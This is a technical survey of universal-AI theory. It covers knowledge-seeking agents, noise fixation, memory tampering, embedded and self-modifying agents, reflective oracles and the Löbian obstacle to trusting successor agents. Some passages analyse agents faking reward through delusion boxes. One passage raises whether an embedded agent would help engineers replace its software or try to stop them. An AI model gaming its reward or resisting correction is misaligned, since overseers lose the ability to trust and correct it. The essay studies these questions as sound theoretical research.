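Orseau proved in 2011 that his knowledge-seeking agent, unlike AIXI, is strongly asymptotically optimal in deterministic computable environments. The proof covers only a certain class of horizon functions, which determine how the agent weights the future.

Roughly, this is because an observation in a deterministic world either fits an environment or rules it out. The true environment always fits, so it keeps its initial weight while others are ruled out. The total weight of the environments that still fit starts at 1 or less and can only fall, so the agent can make only a limited number of big discoveries. For example, it can remove a hundredth of the original weight at most 100 times.

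The agent also doesn't stop exploring too early. If some plan would still teach it a lot in the true world, that plan's expected value cannot fade to zero, because the probability the agent assigns to the true world doesn't fade to zero. So once the agent expects to learn almost nothing from any plan, almost nothing is left for it to learn within its horizon.

"Optimal" here means optimal over the agent's own horizon. An agent that looks one step ahead has no reason to walk down a long, empty corridor to a library it has never entered, so it would count as an optimal explorer even if it stood at the near end of the corridor forever.

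Contrived priors also constrain a knowledge seeker less than they constrain AIXI. Under the dogmatic prior, AIXI obeyed an arbitrary policy because it expected zero reward if it disobeyed, but a knowledge seeker doesn't care about reward. A designer could instead give it a prior under which its world would almost certainly go blank after the first disobedience. The agent might then obey for a long time, but only while it could still learn something by obeying. After that, it could learn only by disobeying, even if it was almost sure that its world would go blank.

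### Getting hooked on noise

Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA work only if the world contains no real randomness. Suppose an agent considers two environments equally likely. In both, it can flip a fair coin or pull a lever. The lever turns on a red light in the first environment and a green light in the second.

| Action | Entropy | Noise | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the coin | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
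| Pull the lever for the first time | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Pull the lever again | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Shannon-KSA values the coin and the lever equally at first. Once it has pulled the lever, the coin is the only source of entropy left, so the agent flips it forever. Square-KSA does the same, because its expected utility is −0.5 for each coin flip and −1 for each further pull of the lever. KL-KSA pulls the lever at once and then has no preference between the two, since it can learn nothing from either.

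Noise can also prevent Shannon-KSA from learning at all. If a six-sided die replaces the coin, each roll has 2.6 bits of entropy. The agent therefore rolls the die instead of pulling the lever at every step, and never discovers which world it is in. Orseau's own example is an agent that stares at a detuned television.

Aslanides and colleagues explain the mistake using the mixture ξ(e) = Σ_ν w(ν) · ν(e), where e is an observation. The product w(ν) · ν(e) is below 1 either because the agent is unsure which environment is true (w(ν) < 1) or because an environment is noisy (ν(e) < 1). In a deterministic world only the first is possible, so an improbable observation always rules out at least one environment. An agent that uses only ξ(e) cannot distinguish uncertainty from noise.

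KL-KSA will still explore a random process if it can learn about the process's probabilities. If it considers a coin equally likely to be fair or to land heads 90 per cent of the time, the first flip is worth about 0.15 bits. It will flip the coin until it is nearly sure which kind it is, after which further flips have almost no value to it. Orseau tentatively expected KL-KSA to be less fixated on a single source of information than his earlier agent, leaving it from time to time to explore elsewhere and then coming back.

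### What KL-KSA learns, and what it does about traps

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) defined KL-KSA for any countable class of stochastic environments and any prior over them. They focused mainly on the class of all computable stochastic environments, with a prior based on Solomonoff's. They proved that the agent does not treat noise as information, learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, and avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps.

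The result about noise follows from Bayes' rule. If every environment gives the same probability to what the agent sees, the update multiplies each belief by 1, so the information gain is zero.

The result about untaken actions distinguishes knowledge-seeking agents from AIXI more strikingly. Leike and Hutter note that a Bayesian agent with Solomonoff's prior learns the value of the policy it follows, but generally doesn't learn what would have happened if it had acted otherwise. This is why the agent that always pressed the lamp's button could never tell Steady from Wired.

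KL-KSA does better because its prediction errors must fade, even for plans it decides against. Suppose its prediction for some untried plan stayed wrong. The agent would still give the true environment some weight, and that environment's probabilities for the plan's results would differ from the mixture's, so the plan would keep a positive information value. The agent would keep choosing that plan, or one with a higher information value, and would go on learning at a rate that didn't fade. This is impossible because the amount to be learned is limited. If the true environment starts with a weight of 2^−100, the total expected divergence between its probabilities and the agent's predictions over the agent's life is at most 100 bits.

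The guarantee applies to actions available from the agent's current situation. An agent that fell into a pit on its first day could satisfy the guarantee by correctly predicting that nothing it tries will get it out, even if it knew almost nothing about the world outside the pit.

In an inescapable trap, the agent sees the same thing whatever it does and whichever environment is true, so it can gain no more information. An agent that only wanted to predict its future perfectly would have a reason to enter one. Orseau warns against confusing this goal with knowledge-seeking, and says that the knowledge-seeking agent assigns no value to entering one.

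An uncertain trap is different, because the agent values finding out whether it is a trap. Suppose the agent has 11 steps left and ten unread books, each of which takes one step to read and contains one bit. There is also a door that is equally likely to lead to a trap or an empty cupboard. Opening it takes one step and yields one bit.

- If it opens the door first, it expects 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 bits.
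- If it reads all the books first and then opens the door, it gets 11 bits.

The agent therefore opens the door last, so it avoids a possible trap only while it still has something better to learn.

### An entropy seeker that prefers the end of the world

Shannon-KSA can fail when it uses a semimeasure, even if no environment produces random observations. Leike and Hutter construct an example with two equally likely environments, two actions, and an agent that considers only the next observation. The environment either produces that observation or ends.

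| Action | First environment | Second environment | Value without normalization | Value with normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | prints 0 with probability 0.1 | prints 1 with probability 0.1 | 0.432 bits | 1 bit |
| β | prints 0 with probability 0.5 | prints 0 with probability 0.5 | 0.5 bits | 0 bits |

Only action α distinguishes the two environments. Under the mixture, α produces 0 and 1 with probability 0.05 each, so its entropy is 2 × 0.05 × log₂ 20 = 0.432. Action β produces 0 with probability 0.5, so its entropy is 0.5 × log₂ 2 = 0.5. The agent chooses β and learns nothing, because it treats uncertainty about whether the world will end as knowledge.

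Leike and Hutter fix this with Solomonoff's normalization, which reverses the preference (see the last column). The rescaled prior predicts as well as the original.

However, the repair also makes the agent ignore the possibility that the world might end. It values α at a full bit, although nine times out of ten it will see nothing, so the expected information is only 0.1 bits. If missing probability means death, as Martin and colleagues suggest, a normalized knowledge seeker will accept a 90 per cent risk of dying for one bit, even if a safe action offers half a bit. Counting "no observation" as a possible result would not fix Shannon-KSA, which would then value β at 1 bit and α at only 0.57. It would work for KL-KSA, whose expected information gain would be 0.1 bits for α and zero for β.

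### Lending curiosity to AIXI

Knowledge-seeking can also fix the flaw Orseau found in AIXI. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp normally maximizes reward under its mixture. But whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold εₜ, it acts like KL-KSA for one effective horizon, the number of steps that contain all but a fraction εₜ of the remaining discount weight.

The threshold falls over time. One suitable choice with γ = 0.99 is εₜ = 1/√t, which leads to bursts of 459 steps around step 10,000 and 688 steps around step 1,000,000. With the two levers, BayesExp would return to B whenever it expected to learn enough from the unchecked dates, so it would eventually discover a late payout.

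BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable stochastic environments if the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Geometric discounting meets this condition. The agent explores in a shrinking fraction of its steps, so the effect of the lost reward on its long-run average shrinks to zero. When it isn't exploring, it has little left to learn that could change its choice.

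Leike and Hutter did not expect BayesExp itself to be limit computable, because it has to find exactly optimal policies. They built a version that uses nearly optimal policies and proved that it is limit computable and still weakly asymptotically optimal. They also proved that a knowledge-seeking agent that only has to come within ε of the optimal value is limit computable.

### The agents in a maze

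In 2013, Orseau and colleagues ran several toy experiments in which KL-KSA behaved as they expected. In 2017, Aslanides and colleagues compared all three knowledge seekers in a maze on a 10-by-10 grid.

An agent in the maze can move in four directions or stand still. It sees only which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls. One tile contains a dispenser that looks like an empty tile but gives 100 units of reward with probability 0.75 at each step. The knowledge seekers observe this reward but get no utility from it. Aslanides and colleagues scored the knowledge seekers by the share of reachable tiles they had visited and averaged each result over 50 runs. The agents estimated the value of their plans from 600 sampled futures, each six steps long.

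In the first version, the agent knows everything about the maze except where the dispenser is. It starts with 100 equally likely hypotheses, one per tile, or about 6.6 bits of uncertainty. Once it sees a payout, it knows the dispenser's location and has nothing left to learn. Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA then stay at the dispenser, because its random payouts are the only remaining source of entropy. Each step there yields 0.81 bits of entropy, so after nine steps Shannon-KSA has collected more from the payouts than the 6.6 bits it could gain by locating the dispenser.

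KL-KSA visits slightly more of the maze, but this is weak evidence that it explores better. By then it has no preference between moving and staying, and it reaches the extra tiles because it breaks ties at random.

The second version is a better test because the agent is also unsure which tiles are walls and where dispensers might be. All three agents explored more, and KL-KSA explored considerably more than the other two. In one run it found the dispenser within 36 steps, ignored it, and had discovered more than 90 per cent of the maze by step 440. It still assigned some value to tiles it had already visited, because another visit improved its estimate of how likely they were to give a reward. The AIXI-style reward agents had almost stopped exploring the maze by about step 150 in either version.

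These results support the theory in a small world whose rules the designers built into the agents. The results are least reliable for Shannon-KSA, because the planner requires a maximum utility and −log₂ ξ has no upper limit, so the programmers have to choose one arbitrarily. Square-KSA's utility lies between −1 and 0, and KL-KSA's cannot exceed the entropy of a uniform prior.

### Can an agent fake knowledge?

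Orseau's main argument for knowledge-seeking as a goal is that an agent cannot fake knowledge by manipulating its environment, as it can fake reward. For KL-KSA, this is correct in a precise sense. If the agent sends the lever's red or green light through a delusion box, the output depends only on the light, whatever program the agent chooses. The program can preserve, invert or destroy the light's one bit of information, but it cannot add any.

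This holds for any number of environments, noisy or not. It also holds for an agent that is still learning, because whatever the agent learns by testing the box is real knowledge about the box. Ring and Orseau's argument did not cover this case.

For the two earlier agents, the claim is false in a world with randomness. If the box contains a random number generator, Shannon-KSA can make it print random digits and collect entropy forever without learning anything. Orseau argues that an agent already knows whatever it would add to its environment, but this argument fails for random digits because nobody knows them in advance.

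What counts as knowledge for KL-KSA depends on how its designers divide the possibilities into hypotheses. Suppose the agent encounters a shuffled, face-down deck of 52 cards. If its hypotheses treat the shuffled deck as a single environment, the top card has 5.7 bits of entropy but gives no information about which environment the agent is in, so the agent has no reason to turn it over. If they include a separate environment for every possible order, the same card gives 5.7 bits of information. The agent doesn't deceive itself in either case, but in the first it ignores a fact about its world, and in the second it may spend a long time on cards whose order is unimportant to people.

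KL-KSA values a bit of information about playing cards as much as a bit about the cause of a disease, and without a teacher it cannot learn which questions matter. The knowledge it gains can therefore be genuine but as useless to its designers as faked reward. Its utility function also ignores the effects of its experiments on others.

Orseau's suspicion that no other non-trivial goal has this protection seems too strong. Hibbard's agent, which bets on the position of a switch in its learned model, cannot raise its score by inventing observations either. Ring and Orseau's survival agent cannot fake its survival, but only because their model gives it a reliable report of its code. KL-KSA is distinctive because its protection works without anyone first having to identify a switch, or a person, in the agent's model.

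The protection depends on the agent's memory. AIXI-style agents remember their whole history, but Orseau and Ring studied agents whose memory the environment can read and rewrite, and found that such an agent will generally have difficulty noticing the changes. Suppose KL-KSA could erase its memory of the lever and pull it again. If its utility adds up the divergence at every update, it gains one bit each time and can repeat this forever. If its utility is the total fall in entropy, it loses a bit by forgetting and regains it by relearning, so it gains nothing overall. The two definitions have the same expected value as long as the agent never forgets.

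## Agents computed by their own environment, 2012–2025

In the models described so far, the environment could store and even rewrite an agent's code, but something outside the environment always ran it. In 2012, Orseau and Ring published two companion papers that removed the agent's remaining protection from the environment. One put the agent's memory inside the environment, and the other put all of its computation there too.

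### Memories that the environment can rewrite

Orseau and Ring, in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, begin with agents that trust their memories. At each step, the environment's output becomes the agent's entire record of its past. The agent can detect some forgeries, because a recorded action that it would never have taken proves the record false. But an environment can avoid this test. For example, it can let the agent act for 100 steps, cut the record back to the first 50, change the last observation and let the agent continue from there. The agent would have taken every action left in the record, so if the environment keeps doing this, the agent loses half of its history without detecting the loss.

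A reliable watch would reveal the missing steps, so the environment would have to construct a false past of the right length, which requires predicting what the agent would have done. Orseau and Ring argue that some environments can keep deceiving reward agents and prediction-seeking agents forever, because the behavior of these agents may become predictable. They expect a knowledge-seeking agent to be fooled only a finite number of times, because no environment can keep predicting its choices. They have not proved this, since their argument relies on a convergence result for agents with intact memories, and they admit that an environment might still succeed by systematically transforming the real record.

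Unreliable memory also changes which behaviour is best. Suppose an agent chooses between two doors every day, and after each day without a reward the environment resets the agent's memory to the same state. The environment records which door the agent opens on the second day and, from the third day on, puts the reward behind the other door. A deterministic agent acts the same way whenever its memory is in the same state, so it keeps opening the empty door. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin finds the reward half the time.

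Orseau and Ring prove this for any number of actions. In their environment, every action except the one from the second day earns a reward of 1, so with n actions a uniformly random agent averages 1 − 1/n. (Their proof gives 1/n, which is correct only for two actions.) With 100 actions, the random agent averages 0.99 and every deterministic agent, including AIXI, gets 0. A pseudo-random number generator wouldn't help, because the environment would reset its state along with the rest of the memory. An agent with intact memory doesn't need randomness, since it can try another action after a failure.

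An agent that knows its memory may be false has a harder problem, because it doesn't know how many steps have passed. To work out how it reached its present memory, it must consider what it would have done in every earlier state, and those choices depend on the same reasoning it is now trying to carry out. Orseau and Ring stop this regress by averaging over all possible sequences of actions, but they suspect there is no uniquely correct way to assign the probabilities.

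### The best bits to start with

Orseau and Ring's model in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* starts with a self-modifying agent that has limited computing steps and bits of memory, then lets the environment make arbitrary changes to the agent's program and memory. No reward agent can do well in every such environment, because for each agent there is an environment that reads its code and gives a reward of 0 to that agent and 1 to all others.

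In the last stage, the environment also runs the agent. Separate actions and observations disappear from the mathematics, leaving a block of memory whose contents change over time. If πₜ is the content of the block at step t, the best agent is:

π* = the π₁ of at most l bits with the highest V(π₁)

V(π₁…πₜ) = Σ ρ(πₜ₊₁ | π₁…πₜ) · [ γₜ₊₁ · u(π₁…πₜ₊₁) + V(π₁…πₜ₊₁) ]

The sum runs over everything the block might contain next. ρ is the probability that the world turns the block into those contents, u is the utility of the sequence so far, and γ is the weight of each time step. AIXI's recursion has a maximum at every future step, but this one has a maximum only in the top line, over the initial bits. Orseau and Ring limit the initial program to l bits because the best one might otherwise be infinitely long. They interpret l as the number of bits that programmers are willing to write. After the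 first step, the block can grow, shrink or move.

Their own example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule. The agent is a square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as one pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders can enter the square and destroy the heart.

In a simplified version, a glider has a 10 per cent chance of arriving at each step. It destroys the agent's shield, or its heart if it has no shield. A third component, a builder, replaces a lost shield one step later. Suppose each component takes one bit.

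| Initial contents of the block | Expected steps until the heart is destroyed |
|---|---|
| Heart | 10 |
| Heart and shield | 20 |
| Heart, shield and builder | 110 |

With a three-bit limit, the best agent includes the builder, because the heart is then lost only if gliders arrive on two successive steps.

When the builder replaces the shield, the agent modifies itself. In the equation, this is a change from πₜ to πₜ₊₁ with a probability given by ρ, as are learning, rewriting code, damage by a glider and repair by an engineer. The agent does not have to approve a rewrite unless the initial bits contain a program that requires approval. According to Orseau and Ring, only whoever writes the initial bits makes a genuine choice. They add that the programmers are also part of the environment, so the agent ultimately results from the environment's initial conditions.

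This model therefore covers every agent that edits its own code, but it offers little help in making one safe. The best initial bits lead, by definition, to self-modifications that are good as judged by u and ρ, but if the designers' ρ underestimates how often gliders arrive in pairs, the equation may select a fragile agent. The utility function also need not appear in the agent. The three bits in the example contain no description of survival, so an inspector could not learn the agent's purpose from them.

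Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, grant that this model seems to capture every problem of embedded agents, but they aren't convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence because it makes so few assumptions. It describes an ideal designer's task but doesn't explain how the resulting agent would reason.

### A trade that AIXItl cannot make

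Critics of AIXI wanted to show that an agent designed to act from outside the world can fail when built inside it. To do this, Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI, devised a trading game involving AIXItl, the version of AIXI with limits on time and program length.

The game has two squares and lasts five steps. A robot starts on its home square with goods worth $1, and a trader on the other square has goods worth $100. The robot's score is the value of the goods on its home square at the end. The trader will put down its goods at the third step if it is sure that the robot will do the same. The trader cannot simulate the robot's huge program, so it reads the first eight registers of the robot's memory instead. It trades only if those registers contain a simple program, in a fixed form, that drops the goods and does nothing else that turn.

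A short program written for the game can put the required code in these registers, make the trade and carry the $100 home. AIXItl never does this, no matter how large it is or how often it plays, because it controls only its output register, while the trader inspects the registers that hold AIXItl itself.

The trader, like the environment in the Simpleton Gambit, reacts to the agent's code, and an environment that reads code can be built to punish any agent. Soares answers that his game does not single out AIXItl, since any agent that can write the required program will win. He also describes a game in which no one reads the agent's code. A robot and its partner get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if the partner defects. The robot can get 3 by exploiting a cooperative partner, but only after a long computation that heats up its processor, so a cautious partner defects whenever the robot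 gets hot. AIXItl runs a vast number of programs before every action, so it gets hot even if it would have cooperated, and it ends up with 1 instead of 2.

One critic replied that the successful trading program wins only because its author knew the rules. If designers connected AIXItl's output to its own registers, it could not at first predict the effects of its changes and would probably destroy itself before learning them. The same problem applies to any learning agent that starts without detailed knowledge of its environment. Such an agent might survive only if self-modification were too difficult to do by accident.

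Another critic suggested running AIXItl as a virtual agent whose actions are complete programs for the robot's computer. The computer would back up AIXItl before running each program and restore it afterwards. AIXItl could then write the code the trader wants as an ordinary action. This answers the claim that a machine running AIXItl can't rewrite its own code. But AIXItl has no control over the backup, and a stricter trader could demand the registers where the computer stores that backup. The suggestion also leaves Soares's broader point unanswered. AIXItl is supposed to be at least as good as any other program within its limits, but that result assumes an agent outside its environment.

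Whether AIXI could learn that it has a body is also disputed. Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI* and the discussion below the essay, argues that it could not, because all of its hypotheses concern the causes of its own inputs. It therefore cannot directly represent a world that continues without it. A program that stops producing output represents the end of everything, not just of the agent. Bensinger contrasts AIXI with human adults, who don't routinely drop anvils on their own heads.

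One commenter replied that children would make this kind of mistake too if their parents didn't watch them. Another imagined AIXI running on several machines that share data but are in different places. If someone destroyed one, AIXI would lose its sensors and motors there, so it could learn to protect the others. This is a good reason to think AIXI can learn to avoid partial damage. It is a weaker reason to think AIXI would protect its last machine, because AIXI will never have observed what follows the loss of all its inputs.

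### What happens when AIXI has to predict its own actions

Wyeth (2025) recalls in a forum post that he could find no solid formal proof that AIXI fails as an embedded agent. He and Hutter therefore analysed the most obvious repair, which they call joint AIXI. Ordinary AIXI takes its own actions as given and predicts only what it will observe. Joint AIXI applies the universal prior to the whole history of actions and observations, so each hypothesis must predict both, and the agent's own choices become evidence about which world it is in.

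None of these hypotheses is correct, because AIXI is harder to compute than any program in its own prior and so no such program generates its actions. The usual convergence theorems therefore don't apply. Wyeth and Hutter instead ask how well joint AIXI's predictor would do if an adversary chose the actions.

Wyeth and Hutter consider a simple environment in which each observation is a copy of the agent's last action. Ordinary AIXI's prior includes this rule, and AIXI learns it whatever actions it takes. But for some sequences of actions, the joint predictor never settles on the rule, and the total probability it assigns to the true observations falls to zero. If Solomonoff's normalization is applied first, the joint predictor learns to predict any deterministic environment that never stops. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to random environments. Normalization would also make the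 agent ignore the risk of death.

These results do not settle whether joint AIXI fails, because the agent may never choose the actions that make its predictor inaccurate. They also do not cover self-modification. Joint AIXI's hypotheses describe its actions as part of the world, but no action can change its actual decision rule.

### Oracles that can answer questions about themselves

A more thorough repair is to give the agent hypotheses powerful enough to include agents like itself, but self-reference is an obstacle. If a program can check which of two outputs, α or β, it is more likely to produce, and then produces the other one, any definite answer to that check is wrong.

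In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoided this contradiction with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that a program can query to find out whether some program, possibly itself, will produce a given output with probability above p. The oracle returns yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, and may return either at random if it equals p. In the example, the program queries whether its probability of printing α is above 1/2, then prints β after a yes and α after a no. If the oracle returned yes 70 per cent of the time, the program would print α only 30 per cent of the time, so the oracle should always have returned no. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to return yes exactly half the time.

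Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used such an oracle to define reflective AIXI, which can consider environments containing agents as powerful as itself. The same idea resolves an old problem in game theory. A Bayesian player is guaranteed to learn its opponent's strategy only if it gives that strategy some probability from the start, which is called having a grain of truth. But a player's best strategy, given its uncertainty about its opponents, is usually more complicated than any strategy it considered, so its hypotheses exclude opponents who reason the same way.

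Some very small sets of strategies avoid this. For example, players of a repeated game might consider only strategies that cooperate until a chosen step, or until another player defects, and then defect forever. A player who is uncertain which of these strategies the others are using does best with a strategy of the same kind. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses a reflective oracle to construct a far larger set. This set contains every computable strategy and the best strategy for every reasonable prior over the set. The paper extends and corrects a 2016 conference paper by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein.

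"A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem" (2016) proves that some agents with access to a reflective oracle can learn to play any computable game, even if they don't know its rules. Each agent repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and acts as though it were true, a method called Thompson sampling. For any margin ε, the probability that an agent's strategy is within ε of the best response to the others approaches 1 over time. The whole construction, including the oracle, is limit computable.

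Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embedded agents. They see its serious limitation as the assumption of unlimited computation, which makes it unclear how the approach would treat recursive self-improvement. One of the main reasons to rewrite a program is to make it faster, which would not help an agent with unlimited computation.

### An agent that learns what it will do

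In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replaced most of AIXI's search through possible futures with learning. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has the usual mixture ξ over environments and a second mixture ζ over policies that it might itself be following. It updates ζ by Bayes' rule as it observes its own actions, then chooses:

action = the a with the highest Q(h, a), where Q is the expected reward if the environment follows ξ and the agent's later actions follow ζ

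Self-AIXI optimizes only its next action and uses a self-model to predict its later ones. Each time it chooses a better action than the self-model predicted, it updates the self-model on that action.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's, provided that its own policy is among those it considers and that it is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, the second condition means its predictions about itself can't be much worse in situations it avoids than in those it enters. Suppose an agent that violates this condition can repeatedly choose between a guaranteed reward of 0.6 and a room with two levers, one giving a reward of 1 and the other nothing. If it expects to pull each lever half the time, it values the room at 0.5 and takes the guaranteed reward. Inside the room it would immediately pull the better lever, but it never goes in, so it never learns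 this about itself.

They conjecture that Self-AIXI is sensible off-policy except in some exotic cases. Wyeth and colleagues satisfy the other condition by using reflective oracles to construct a self-predicting agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. Catt and colleagues tested simplified versions of both agents and found that Self-AIXI did better than AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

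Unlike AIXI, Self-AIXI can be uncertain about its future behaviour. But the policies in ζ are only predictions. The agent keeps the same decision rule, and the convergence proof does not allow for actions that replace it.

### Universes that contain the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines joint prediction, self-prediction and reflective oracles. Each of the agent's hypotheses is a whole universe, describing how the agent and everything around it will behave and learn. A universal prior gives more weight to simpler universes, and a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. The agent therefore begins with some expectation that others will resemble it, and treats its own choices as evidence about theirs.

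An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of the other player's choice can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Defecting gains a player one unit whatever the other does, so standard game theory recommends it. Now suppose the agent believes there is a probability q that the other player will make the same choice it does. Its expected payoff is 2q from cooperating and q + 3(1 − q), or 3 − 2q, from defecting, so it cooperates if q is above 3/4. It therefore cooperates with an exact copy of itself, for which q is 1.

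Meulemans and colleagues prove that their universal agents satisfy the grain-of-truth condition, and that embedded agents which satisfy it come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent acts as well as possible given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how similar the other agents are to it. These beliefs may still be wrong about actions the agent never takes. An agent that always cooperates never learns whether its opponent would also have defected if it had, so it could keep cooperating because it overestimates their similarity.

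Unlike AIXI, an agent of this kind can consider universes in which something other than its own planning changes its behaviour. If engineers are going to replace its software tomorrow, it can in principle predict the new behaviour and take it into account when planning. But the convergence theorems cover how agents predict and choose actions, not how they choose new programs for themselves, so the theorems do not determine whether the agent would help the engineers or try to stop them.

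## Why a proof-based agent struggles to trust its successor, 2013–2016

An embedded agent that wants to improve its own code has to judge a future in which the new code chooses the actions. If the new code is more capable, the agent usually can't predict those choices, since otherwise it could make them itself. It has to rely on general facts about the new code, such as which actions that code will never take. Researchers at MIRI call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, lists it among the problems of designing highly reliable agents.

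Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found that a theorem of logic makes Vingean reflection very hard for an agent that reasons by formal proof. This difficulty is called the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb, who published the theorem in 1955. Yudkowsky announced their draft paper in June 2013, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. The paper describes "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

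### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Such a theory can express statements about its own proofs, because arithmetic can encode strings of symbols as numbers. Write □A for the statement "T proves A". It would be convenient if T could prove □A → A ("if T proves A, then A is true") for every A. Löb's theorem rules this out for any consistent theory:

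if T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

T can therefore prove □A → A only if it can already prove A. For example, a consistent theory does not prove 0 = 1, so it cannot prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 either. That formula amounts to the claim that T is consistent, so this case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The derivation uses three facts about provability. If T proves A, then T also proves □A, because checking a proof is mechanical. T can itself prove this fact, in the form □A → □□A. And T can prove that □(A → B) and □A together give □B. The derivation also needs a sentence L that refers to itself:

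L ↔ (□L → A)

Now suppose that T proves □A → A. T can then reason as follows.

1. Assume □L. Since L is equivalent to □L → A, T also proves □L → A.
2. Under the same assumption, T proves □L. Combining the two, T proves A. So □L → □A.
3. By the supposition, □A → A. So □L → A.
4. Step 3 is equivalent to L, so T has proved L.
5. Since T has proved L, it also proves □L. With step 3, it proves A.

Nothing in these steps depends on what A says, so they work just as well when A is false.

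Theories of rational agents often make the same three assumptions about knowledge or belief, with "the agent knows A" in place of "T proves A". They usually also assume that whatever an agent knows is true, or that it never believes a contradiction. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of this kind become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences, and proposes two replacements.

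### From the theorem to the obstacle

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) examines the obstacle using a simple agent. The agent has a fallback action that its designers consider safe, such as doing nothing, and a clever but untrusted component called the suggester. The suggester proposes an action with a proof in T that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. If the agent verifies the proof, it takes the suggested action. Otherwise, it takes the fallback. As long as the theorems of T are true, this agent never does worse than its fallback.

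Suppose the suggester proposes a rewrite that installs a better suggester and leaves the rest of the design alone. Let G(a) mean "action a is at least as good as the fallback". To approve the rewrite, the agent would like to repeat the argument that convinced its designers:

- Whatever it observes, the new version will either take the fallback or take some action a for which it has a proof of G(a) in T.
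- If T proves G(a), then G(a) is true.
- The new version therefore never does worse than the fallback.

The agent can prove the first line by reading the new code. The second line is □G(a) → G(a), and the agent needs it for every possible action because it doesn't know which one its successor will choose. By Löb's theorem, T proves the second line for every action only if it also proves G(a) for every action, good or bad.

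Suppose the agent controls a dam, its fallback is to leave the gates as they are, and one available action would flood the town below. T would have to prove that flooding the town is at least as good as leaving the gates alone. If T's theorems are true, it cannot prove this, so the agent cannot use this argument to approve its successor, even if the successor is an exact copy of itself. Designers could add the second line to T as an axiom, but T would then be inconsistent and prove every statement, making its proofs worthless. The agent would still approve any action for which its suggester found one of these proofs.

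LessWrong's *tiling agents* describes trust in this setting as a formal proof that later agents' conclusions will be true. This is why the Löbian obstacle is worse than ordinary incompleteness. Every proof-based gate misses some good rewrites, and Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and nothing else. Designers could tolerate a few missed rewrites, but the Löbian obstacle affects the whole class of rewrites that produce another agent that will act on its own proofs.

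The agent has similar trouble with an assistant that only proves theorems. The mathematician Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, imagines a machine that may act once it has verified a statement A. It builds an assistant that uses the same theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine can conclude that A is provable (□A), but it cannot infer A from this. It has to check every line of the proof, although it has already concluded that the check will succeed. The machine can even fail to trust itself, because it might have a short proof that a proof of A exists when the proof of A would be too long to write out.

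Limiting the length of proofs doesn't help much. For any fixed limit, say a billion symbols, T can prove "if A has a proof this short, then A" by checking every proof within the limit, but this is the search the agent wanted to leave to its successor. Andrew Critch has proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that it holds under a weaker assumption about how efficiently a theory can check its own proofs.

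The bounded theorem has a more welcome consequence in game theory. Suppose a program cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma if it finds a proof, at most k symbols long, that its opponent will cooperate. When the program plays against a copy of itself, such a proof would cause the copy to cooperate. The bounded theorem implies that this proof exists once k is large enough, so both programs find it and cooperate.

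### Successors with other theories

The simplest way around this problem is to give the successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and let each Tₙ₊₁ add to Tₙ the axiom "if Tₙ proves A, then A" for each statement A. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because Löb's theorem doesn't prevent T₇ from including these axioms about T₆. That successor can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and can't approve another successor this way.

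Starting with a higher-numbered theory only delays the point at which the agent can no longer trust any successor. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, leaving the code unchanged also counts as choosing a successor, so every decision lowers the number by one. An agent that starts at T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ and makes one decision per second would therefore reach that point in less than twelve days.

According to Weaver, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave two constructions of an infinite sequence of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a level of deductive power fixed at the start. Weaver calls the constructions clever but says they have a nonstandard flavour.

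Fallenstein and Soares were more hopeful about a sequence of theories that Fallenstein found, in which the indices increase instead of decreasing. Every theory in it proves only true statements, and each Tₙ can prove that certain theorems of Tₙ₊₁ are true, so an agent can justify rewrites indefinitely.

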